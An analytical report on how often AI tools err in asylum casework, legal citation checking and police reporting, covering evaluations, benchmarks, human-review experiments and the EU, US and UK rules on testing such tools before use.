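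Technical specialists, who normally check the quality of caseworkers' decisions, reviewed every AI summary before a caseworker could use it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office withdrew those summaries, and caseworkers handled the cases in the usual way. The evaluation doesn't separate fabrications from omissions or other errors. It also doesn't give the number of summaries, but if each of the 334 logged cases had one, the specialists rejected roughly 30.

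Among users of the summaries that passed, 23% were not fully confident in them. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) presents this as 23% of caseworkers, but the survey had 26 replies, so the figure represents about six people. Only 42%, or 11 people, thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information. Some caseworkers noted that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

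Nobody appears to have measured the policy search tool's accuracy directly. About 31 of the 39 people who replied to a survey about it were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and two were not. But a caseworker asking about an unfamiliar country may be unable to tell when an answer omits an exception. Users reported that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, so it may be easier to check than the summarising tool.

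### What screening out faulty summaries concealed

Withdrawing the faulty summaries protected the applicants, whose claims were real. It also meant that the pilot could not measure what happens when a faulty summary reaches a caseworker. The harm from such summaries depends on three shares:

decisions changed = cases × share of summaries that are faulty × share of those faults that caseworkers miss × share of missed faults that change the decision

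The pilot estimated the first share but made it impossible to observe the other two. The table shows two hypothetical scenarios for 1,000 cases, assuming that 9% of summaries are faulty and that the specialists in the pilot caught them all.

| Faults caseworkers miss | Missed faults that change a decision | Decisions changed in the pilot | Decisions changed without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | about 1 |
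| 70% | 50% | 0 | about 32 |

The pilot would have produced the same reassuring result in both situations. The Home Office could have safely measured the missing shares by giving caseworkers faulty summaries of closed cases.

Screening also makes the time saving harder to interpret, because the reported figure covers only the caseworker's time. The 23 minutes were a 32% saving, which implies that caseworkers without the tool took about 72 minutes to review a transcript. A specialist looking for omissions has to read the transcript too. If that also took 72 minutes, checking each summary took longer than the caseworker saved by using it.

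The specialists may also have rejected more summaries of long or complicated interviews. If so, the remaining cases would have been easier than average, and excluding the harder ones would account for some of the apparent saving.

### Whether the decisions were as good

The Home Office compared decisions made with and without the summarising tool. Reviewers checked a sample from each group using Calibre, the department's system for recording quality assessments, and upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both. They attributed none of the faulty decisions to the tool. The evaluation concludes that the tool "did not impact on decision quality".

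That conclusion is too strong for such a small comparison. The evaluation doesn't give its sample sizes, but even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points. The share of satisfactory decisions could have fallen from 51% to 42% without the comparison reliably detecting it.

The 51% is the actual figure for routine checks in the year to March 2025, which covers all of the pilots. It comes from *An inspection of asylum casework* by the borders inspector, Tuckett (2026). Its figures also show that 7% of decisions received the lowest score, which usually means the outcome was probably wrong.

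Tuckett also gives reasons to doubt the scores. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. When senior caseworkers checked technical specialists' assessments of decisions in the year to March 2025, they found only 28% satisfactory. Technical specialists also screened the pilot's summaries, so the 9% figure depends on the judgement of staff in the same role.

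Very few caseworkers had used the summarising tool by then, so these scores give a rough human baseline for decisions, though not for summaries. The pilot didn't measure how often an unaided caseworker reading 50 pages overlooks an important fact, so it can't show whether the tool omits such facts more or less often.

The evaluation doesn't break down the 9% by nationality, language or use of an interpreter either. It found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups for the most common nationality, but the pilot was too small to test every group. The average could hide large differences, since it would still be 9% if a fifth of interviews had a fault rate of 25% and the rest had a rate of 5%. The legal opinion warns that LLMs can be less accurate about cultures that English-language texts rarely describe, which makes such a gap plausible.

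### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers had access to the policy search tool by July 2025. In a survey that month, 95 of 252 caseworkers told inspectors they had used it. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant, and 21 disagreed. Tuckett found the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". Inspectors found that staff had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters.

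The summarising tool followed on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, the minister then responsible for asylum had answered an MP's question about the error rates of both tools. The answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), repeated the 9% and 23% from the 2024 pilot and gave no newer figures.

Newer figures for the summarising tool came from freedom of information requests. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) explains how the specialists marked the summaries.

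| Check | Summaries checked | What made a summary fail | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | All (number unpublished) | Inaccurate or missing information | 9% |
| 2026, first review | 203 | Low score for factual consistency, or not useful for getting to know the case | 45 (22%) |
| 2026, second review | 56 of the 203 | Not published separately | 30 (15% of the 203) |

In the first review, 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, and the published figures don't account for the other 19. Summaries that failed or that reviewers flagged went to a second review. If the 56 summaries in the second review included all 45 failures, the second reviewers overturned at least 15 of them. So even specialists may often disagree about whether a summary is acceptable.

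The rise in the failure rate from 9% to 22% or 15% doesn't prove that the tool got worse, because the pass mark changed. The 2026 form scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't make a summary fail. A summary that was consistent and seemed useful could therefore pass despite a serious omission. The 2026 test looks weaker than the pilot's at catching omissions, which makes its higher failure rate more worrying.

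Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked only about 0.3% of summaries. The true share may be higher, because that figure assumes about 70,000 cases in four months, which is more than the whole backlog of undecided cases in November 2025. The sample size is also a smaller problem than the objection suggests. If the 203 summaries were chosen at random, the first-review failure rate would probably be between 17% and 28%. The bigger problem is that the Home Office hasn't published how it chose the summaries, or the results by language or nationality.

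Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. If even 15% of summaries were faulty, caseworkers missed nearly all the faults or didn't report them. The policy search tool has no comparable checks. In April, Norris described specialist testing of the tool as continuing, but in August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped.

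It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Many things other than AI could explain these changes, including a smaller backlog and high staff turnover.

### A human decides every claim

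Ministers' main defence is that neither tool decides anything. The day after the summarising tool's launch, Norris said in an answer that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every supporting document. The Home Office also has good reason to want faster decisions. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for an initial decision, and caseworkers with less to search through might make better decisions as well as faster ones.

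Critics reply that people can't notice what a summary leaves out unless they know what was in the interview. Caseworkers who read the whole transcript carefully could catch an omission, but the 23-minute saving that ministers cite came from reviewing transcripts faster. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

Some caseworkers in the pilot used the summary as a refresher, and knowing the outline of a story can make the full transcript quicker to read. But the pilot didn't record how much of each transcript people read, so its results don't show whether the time saved came from faster reading or from skipped pages. Skipping is a realistic risk, given that 86% of caseworkers in the inspectors' survey disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% thought senior managers prioritised quantity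 over quality.

The legal opinion suggests a safer design, in which the tool would index the transcript and show, for example, where the applicant describes torture. A caseworker would then have to read the applicant's own words. The index couldn't misstate what the applicant said, though it could still miss a relevant passage.

The applicant is best placed to notice an omission. Applicants or their lawyers can obtain the transcript and the recording, but they don't see the AI summary before the decision. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them it has used AI.

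### The legal challenge so far

This secrecy is central to the barristers' argument that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully. They say fairness requires it to tell applicants about the AI and show them the output. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* describes their other grounds. A caseworker who relies on a summary may fail to consider relevant evidence or base a decision on a factual error. The Home Office may also have failed in its duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and risk of discrimination before using them. The barristers add that data protection law requires it to handle applicants' personal information accurately and openly.

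The opinion is advice commissioned by a campaign group, and no court appears to have ruled on its arguments. A claimant would also struggle to prove that a summary affected a decision, because applicants don't know what their summaries contained. The Home Office responded in March 2026 that AI "will not decide asylum claims" and would support decisions by trained officials, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*.

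Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. In October 2026 the borders inspector asked the group for more information while choosing subjects for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector has not confirmed plans to inspect the tools. The Home Office told WIRED it had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout.

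## Whether software and human reviewers catch the errors

The Home Office relies on caseworkers to catch faults in AI summaries, while Axon relies on police officers and courts rely on the lawyers who sign briefs. The best citation-checking software now finds nearly every invented case, but it misses many subtler errors and raises many false alarms. Experiments suggest that human reviewers do better if they go back to the source or form their own view before seeing the AI's output.

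### A test for citation checkers

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well software finds false citations. It contains 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from the pre-chatbot appeal briefs described earlier, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are the older models' statements of what a case held, which the researchers had checked by hand.

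The main checker was an AI agent, a model that chooses its own next step. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, search the web, open a decision and search its text. It kept a running record of what it had confirmed and could take up to 30 steps per text. The researchers tried this design with five models, and GPT-5 found the most errors. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, with the newer Opus 4.8 model and similar tools.

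The table shows recall, the share of errors each system found, on the 390 texts set aside for testing.

| Type of error | Number in the whole benchmark | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation from different cases | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |
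| All errors | 1,107 | 84.4% | 62.8% |

The perfect score for nonexistent cases slightly overstates GPT-5's ability, because the planted citations named series of law reports that don't exist, whereas the invented citations in Nevada County led to real pages about other disputes. The errors in the second row are more like those in Nevada County, and GPT-5 found all of them too. Search made a large difference, as GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors without any tools.

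Recall alone would make a checker that flagged everything look perfect. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of warnings that are real errors:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The score is low if either number is low. GPT-5's agent scored 55.0%, and rearranging the formula gives its precision:

*P* = F1 × *R*/(2*R* − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844)/(1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

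The calculation works only if precision and recall count the same units across the same texts. Here the unit is a stretch of text that the checker flags, and the result matches the 40.8% precision that Liu and colleagues report. At that precision, about three in five of the agent's warnings were false alarms. Claude Code missed more errors, but its precision of 76.1% gave it the best F1 score, 68.8%.

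### When false citations are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false, which is useful for testing but much higher than GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%. Precision falls as errors become rarer, as the earlier example of survey references showed.

If *s* is the share of citations that are false and *f* is the share of sound citations that the checker wrongly flags, then:

*P* = *Rs*/(*Rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

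If each flagged stretch of text counts as one citation, the benchmark results imply that *f* is about 40% for GPT-5's agent and 6.4% for Claude Code. The table applies those rates to 1,000 citations.

| False citations per 1,000 | GPT-5 agent: warnings | GPT-5 agent: precision | Claude Code: warnings | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 (as in the benchmark) | 509 | 41% | 203 | 76% |
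| 50 | 422 | 10% | 93 | 34% |
| 10 | 404 | 2% | 70 | 9% |

These estimates are rough because a checker may flag two passages for one citation, and real briefs contain a different mix of errors. Still, a judge should not treat a warning from either system as proof that a lawyer invented something.

A checker with low precision can still be useful. In the last row, a clerk could check Claude Code's 70 warnings instead of all 1,000 citations and find about six of the ten false ones. With GPT-5's agent, the clerk would find eight but have to make 404 checks. A clerk with time for that many might prefer to read everything that matters to the outcome instead.

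Long documents are also a problem. GPT-5's agent took an average of 15.3 steps on texts that typically had two citations, and it reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. Of the misses that Liu and colleagues analysed, 36.7% occurred because the agent ran out of steps. It often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed. Another 30.6% occurred because the agent was unreliable, for example stopping before it had checked every citation.

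### Case law behind paywalls

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The test texts included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly labelled 65.9% of these citations as hallucinations. With GPT-5 the share was 25.0%, and the agent confirmed 40 of the rest through other searches.

Missing page numbers also help explain the poor results in detecting wrong page citations. American court decisions are in the public domain, but the page numbers that lawyers cite often come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the decisions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so a checker that relies on it could approve a citation to an overruled case.

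The official federal records system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 a search. A prisoner or anyone else without a lawyer is therefore more likely to need a free chatbot and less able to check its output. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers all the country's courts, and one tribunal could reasonably expect a litigant to check a case with "a simple search". Liu and colleagues argue that wider public access would improve checking by both people and software.

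### Real cases that don't support the claim

A checker can fail even when it has the cited text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a passage from a brief or court opinion, along with the text of the cited page or decision, and asked whether the source supported the claim. Verma had replaced the cited case with another in some examples and changed only the page number in others.

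The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. They caught fewer of the citations to a wrong page, 52% to 83% in briefs and 37% to 61% in court opinions. The table shows the results on briefs for three of the newer models. The last two columns show results from a stricter prompt, which told the model to check quotations word for word and not to accept a page merely because it covered the right topic.

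| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% | 89.0% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% | 77.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% | 89.2% | 19.0% |

With the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 offers the best balance. But if 1% of citations had a wrong page, only about 10% of the citations it flagged would actually have one.

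The checkers also hallucinated. Verma changed the page number in a citation for a rule about reading statements in context, from page 364 of the decision to page 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that does not appear on the page. About two thirds of GPT-5's misses came with an invented justification like this. A lawyer who read only the checker's explanation would become more confident in the wrong citation.

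An ordinary text search, without any AI, would catch many of these mistakes. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the claim included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Given the text of the sources, a search would also have exposed the three invented quotations in Farris's appeal.

Wrong page numbers are a strict test, because the right passage may be only a few pages away, where a reader could find it. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some apparent misses may have been correct answers.

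Models are much better at catching a false claim when it is about a decision's content and they have the whole decision. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested this with 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims and contradicted half. The remaining quarter added something plausible that the decision did not contain, such as the length of a defendant's sentence or another case.

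The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly. It accepted 3.5% of the false claims and almost never rejected a supported one. If 1% of claims were false and those rates held, at least about two thirds of the claims it flagged would be false, a far higher share than for the other checkers. But Gemini 3 Flash had also extracted the real-life examples on which the researchers modelled the test claims, and it appears to have written the claims. This may have made them unusually easy for it to classify. The researchers also left out decisions that triggered AI safety filters, including some with detailed accounts of homicide or sexual violence, so the result may not apply to the most serious criminal cases.

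Across all seven models, additions were harder to catch than contradictions. The models accepted 15.4% of claims that the decision did not mention and 4.3% of claims that it contradicted. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted nearly half of the additions. This is worrying for police reports and case summaries, where an invented detail such as clear weather may not contradict anything in the source.

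Some of the accepted additions were arguably harmless. One claim described an offence as leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone, while the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law. The description was legally accurate, but the models had to supply it from memory. Only eight claims got past all seven models, so comparing several models' answers could catch many of the other errors.

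None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and all concern case law. A checker for police reports would need the recording and have to handle poor audio and several speakers.

### How a false report changes memory

Police officers can check a draft against their memory of the incident, as long as reading the draft doesn't change that memory. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in 432 people. They read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and rated their impressions of the incident.

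The false details significantly impaired people's memory and affected how they viewed the incident. The effect was stronger among people who identified strongly with the police, which raises concern about officers themselves. But the participants had only read about the incident. An officer who was there might remember it better, or might remember it worse after a violent struggle and several other calls.

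The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage of the incident. They describe these as largely effective in their journal abstract but as partly protective in their conference abstract from May 2026, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* Both safeguards require more effort from the reader than a warning label does, so the experiment doesn't show that a notice such as "drafted with AI" would work.

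People who have watched footage can still misremember it. In two earlier experiments, described in *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), people watched body-camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or did both. According to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, false reports can lead people to remember things the footage did not show. An officer may therefore need to keep the footage open while correcting the draft.

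### Automation bias

A reviewer can also have all the evidence and still give too much weight to the AI. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge whether defendants were guilty. Each person read witness statements in three cases and received advice from a supposed AI system, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants saw the advice before giving their own judgement, and half saw it after.

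| Accurate judgements | Judged before seeing the advice | Judged after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (one case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right advice (both cases correct) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points (an effect size, Cramér's *V*, of 0.29 on a scale from 0, no relationship, to 1). Correct advice raised accuracy by about as much, so an AI system that is usually right can improve decisions on average while making some of them worse.

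Judging first did not fully protect people from the wrong advice. After that group saw the advice, its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2% in the final verdict. The other group's accuracy at that stage was 34.2%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 people simply accepted the wrong advice. Many of the rest settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, even though the statements pointed clearly one way.

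A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, confirmed that seeing wrong advice first pulled people's judgements away from the evidence. Both experiments used laypeople, and the AI gave a verdict instead of a summary. A caseworker reading an asylum summary has no verdict to copy, but may still form an early impression that reading the full transcript does not change.

Agudo and colleagues cite a figure showing that officials in Catalonia's prisons disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. This suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it, because the officials may have had good reason to agree with the tool's many other ratings.

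Judges have similar weaknesses, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion they encounter. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring in judges. Few experiments appear to have directly tested whether judges notice errors in AI-written drafts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had favourable attitudes to AI.

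Checking an AI-drafted police report against footage takes a lot of work and usually finds nothing if the software is good. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error and each comparison takes 30 minutes. A conscientious officer would find one error for every 50 hours of checking. The ACLU argues that LLMs fail just rarely enough to make people complacent. Improving the software could therefore make each remaining error more likely to go unnoticed.

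### When human review works

In the Manchester, New Hampshire, trial of Draft One, officers removed irrelevant material from the AI drafts, fixed inaccuracies and added important facts, according to Techdirt. This editing helps explain why the software saved no measurable time.

In a randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students completed six realistic tasks using a legal research tool called Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview model or no AI. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that work done with Vincent contained fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, and about as many as work done without AI. Few studies include a comparison with unaided work. The trial doesn't show how many errors the students caught, because Vincent retrieves real sources and may have made fewer errors to begin with.

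A later trial at the University of Minnesota suggests that timing matters for lawyers too. It compared using AI from the start with using it only for final editing, and involved about 100 law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who had used AI to study the legal materials did better when they later worked without it. But stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* gives fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the software as possible reasons.

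Knowing a system's error rate may help people resist it. In one experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that the computer was right 68% of the time. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. The researchers thought knowing the error rate had probably made people more sceptical.

Training can also steer people towards tasks where errors are easier to catch. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. One group received JudgeGPT, a research and drafting assistant based on GPT-4, with six 90-minute lessons on using it and checking its output. A second group received the tool with a general course on technology and law, and a third received only the general course.

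The specific training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Courts with more judges who had this training resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The lower appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because people don't appeal over errors they haven't noticed.

Adding reviewers helps only if they can see the source. A supervisor, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each read a police report carefully and miss the same invented threat if none of them watched the footage. Davis Vanguard reported that the police supervisors who approved AI-assisted and ordinary reports at the same rate could not reliably tell the two apart, so they could not have chosen to check the AI-assisted ones more closely.

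An opponent with access to the source has a stronger reason to look for errors. According to the R Street Institute, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and allegations that the judges' own review had missed. Opponents can miss errors too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court refused to award money to the opposing side for fabricated citations, partly because its lawyers had not alerted the court. Verma notes that the lawyers seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them.

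## What law and official guidance require before use

The main rules and guidance in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom rarely require anyone to measure how often an AI tool that writes text makes errors before using it on real cases, and none sets a maximum error rate. Measurement matters because software and human reviewers both miss errors. The table compares six of them, including a draft American rule of evidence.

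| Instrument | Who has to show accuracy | Standard | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer | "Appropriate" accuracy | For court systems, but not for policing or migration |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency using the system | Tests that reflect expected real-world results | No general duty to publish |
| Proposed US Rule 707 | Party offering the evidence | More likely than not to be reliable | No, but the other side gets notice |
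| UK AI Playbook | Public body, as good practice | None fixed | No duty to publish |
| UK transparency standard | Nobody | None | Yes, if the body has performance figures to record |
| Presumption about computers (England and Wales) | Nobody, unless someone casts doubt on the computer | Working correctly | No |

### The EU's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main testing duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count:

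- In law enforcement, assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime; polygraphs and similar tools; evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend (not solely by profiling), or their personality or past criminal behaviour; and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.
- In migration, polygraphs and similar tools; assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk a person poses; helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the evidence; and identifying people, except when checking travel documents.
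- In justice, helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.

The list does not include tools for drafting police reports or witness statements. It probably doesn't include a tool that writes up probation meetings either, unless the tool's purpose is to assess risk. A defence lawyer's research tool is not covered because the justice entry applies only to judicial authorities. Software like the Home Office's summarising tool would come under the asylum entry if an EU country used it.

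Even then, the developer might claim an exemption. Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The Act's introductory text gives indexing, searching, processing text and speech, and translating initial documents as examples of such work. A developer could argue that transcribing or summarising an interview also qualifies. But the exemption doesn't cover a system that materially influences the decision, and a summary that omits the best evidence of danger could do that. It also never covers systems that profile people. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether the exemption applies and has to document it.

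Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy for their purpose. The instructions for use must state that level and how the developer measured it. Developers must also test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. In these three fields, they normally certify their own compliance. A developer could therefore report how often interview summaries contradict the interview without counting what they omit.

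An EU database will make public the instructions for AI systems used in courts. The AI Act excludes the instructions for police and migration systems from the database and requires those systems to be registered in a section closed to the public. An asylum seeker's lawyer therefore could not use the database to look up a system's declared error rate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Garrigues confirms that the 2027 date covers the uses in Annex III. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to have technical standards ready first. That is a fair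 reason, since "appropriate" accuracy means little without an agreed way to measure it, but it delays the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months.

### American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets extra requirements for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. According to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, this means AI whose "output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety.

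Agencies have to follow seven minimum practices for such systems. According to the legal news service Mondaq, these begin with testing and an impact assessment before deployment, followed by continuing monitoring. The tests have to simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to another Mondaq article. Such tests meet the needs of courts and detainees better than a developer's benchmark score, because a tool that does well on clean text may fail on a noisy recording. But the memorandum lets agencies decide what error rate is acceptable.

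The term "principal basis" is also ambiguous. An immigration officer who reads an AI summary and then skims the interview could argue that the interview was the principal basis for the decision. Each agency decides which of its own uses are high-impact.

Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, a deadline that passed in April 2026. They can waive the requirements for a particular system, but they must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. It may therefore be easier for an outsider to find out that an agency skipped a test than to find out how a tested system performed.

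The memorandum doesn't bind state or local agencies, which do most American policing. California's and Utah's laws on AI-written police reports don't require a measured error rate.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to show that the testimony is more likely than not to be helpful, based on sufficient facts, and the result of reliable methods reliably applied. A party might avoid this test by offering a computer's conclusion without an expert. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a face recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button".

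Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same reliability test to the software's output. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "simple scientific instruments" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The advisory committee's revised draft covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and it would require reasonable notice to the other side.

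Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opponent can get access to it. The judge should also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output. An expert could overcome this with validation studies showing a low error rate, though the note doesn't define "low".

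The rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, so it probably wouldn't cover most of the text discussed in earlier sections. An officer's account of a fight is ordinary factual testimony, even if AI drafted it, and case citations in a brief aren't evidence. The rule is more likely to cover translations, because American courts already treat interpreters as experts.

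The Federal Rules of Evidence also mostly don't apply to bail, sentencing, arrest warrants or the revocation of probation, where someone could still lose their liberty because of an invented detail. NACDL's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a comment from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, points out that police often use new technology only to establish probable cause. Prosecutors may never offer the results as evidence, and sometimes the defence never learns of them.

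NACDL objected mainly that the published rule assumed there would be no expert, so prosecutors could save money by presenting software through a lay witness while public defenders would have to pay for an expert to challenge it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) also warns that the rule could encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right that the rule would add a test where the law may have none, but a formal route could still make it more common to present software without an expert. The revised draft partly answers the objection by making an expert the norm.

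Others objected to the rule's scope. The American Association for Justice called it overly broad, according to the law firm Proskauer, and NACDL noted that even a "simple" digital thermometer could be a household gadget or a laboratory instrument. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considered the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed and told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

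In May 2026 the committee decided not to release the revised draft for comment until AI specialists had examined it at its autumn meeting. It doesn't appear to have published a decision since. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

### The UK's playbook and transparency standard

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for public bodies. They include understanding AI's limitations, keeping meaningful human control and managing a system throughout its life, which includes testing it. The playbook is guidance, so departments are not legally required to follow it. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the principles for its asylum tools.

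Government policy requires central departments to publish an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public, with some exemptions. The template has space for the model's performance, but the standard doesn't require departments to run a particular test or reach a certain score. It also hasn't ensured that records are published before tools are used, as the unfinished record for Justice Transcribe shows. Alsherif and Deen found no record for either asylum tool in June 2026.

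### The presumption that computers work correctly

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly. The UK government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), summarises the principle as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it has to prove that it worked.

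Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on the party offering a computer-produced document. The document was inadmissible unless that party showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government.

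The Post Office scandal discredited the presumption that computers work correctly. The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls reported by Horizon, its accounting system. Courts presumed the figures were accurate, but Computer Weekly reports that errors in Horizon had created shortfalls that did not exist. Many defendants had no practical way to prove a fault in a system that the Post Office controlled. Hundreds of people have since had their convictions overturned.

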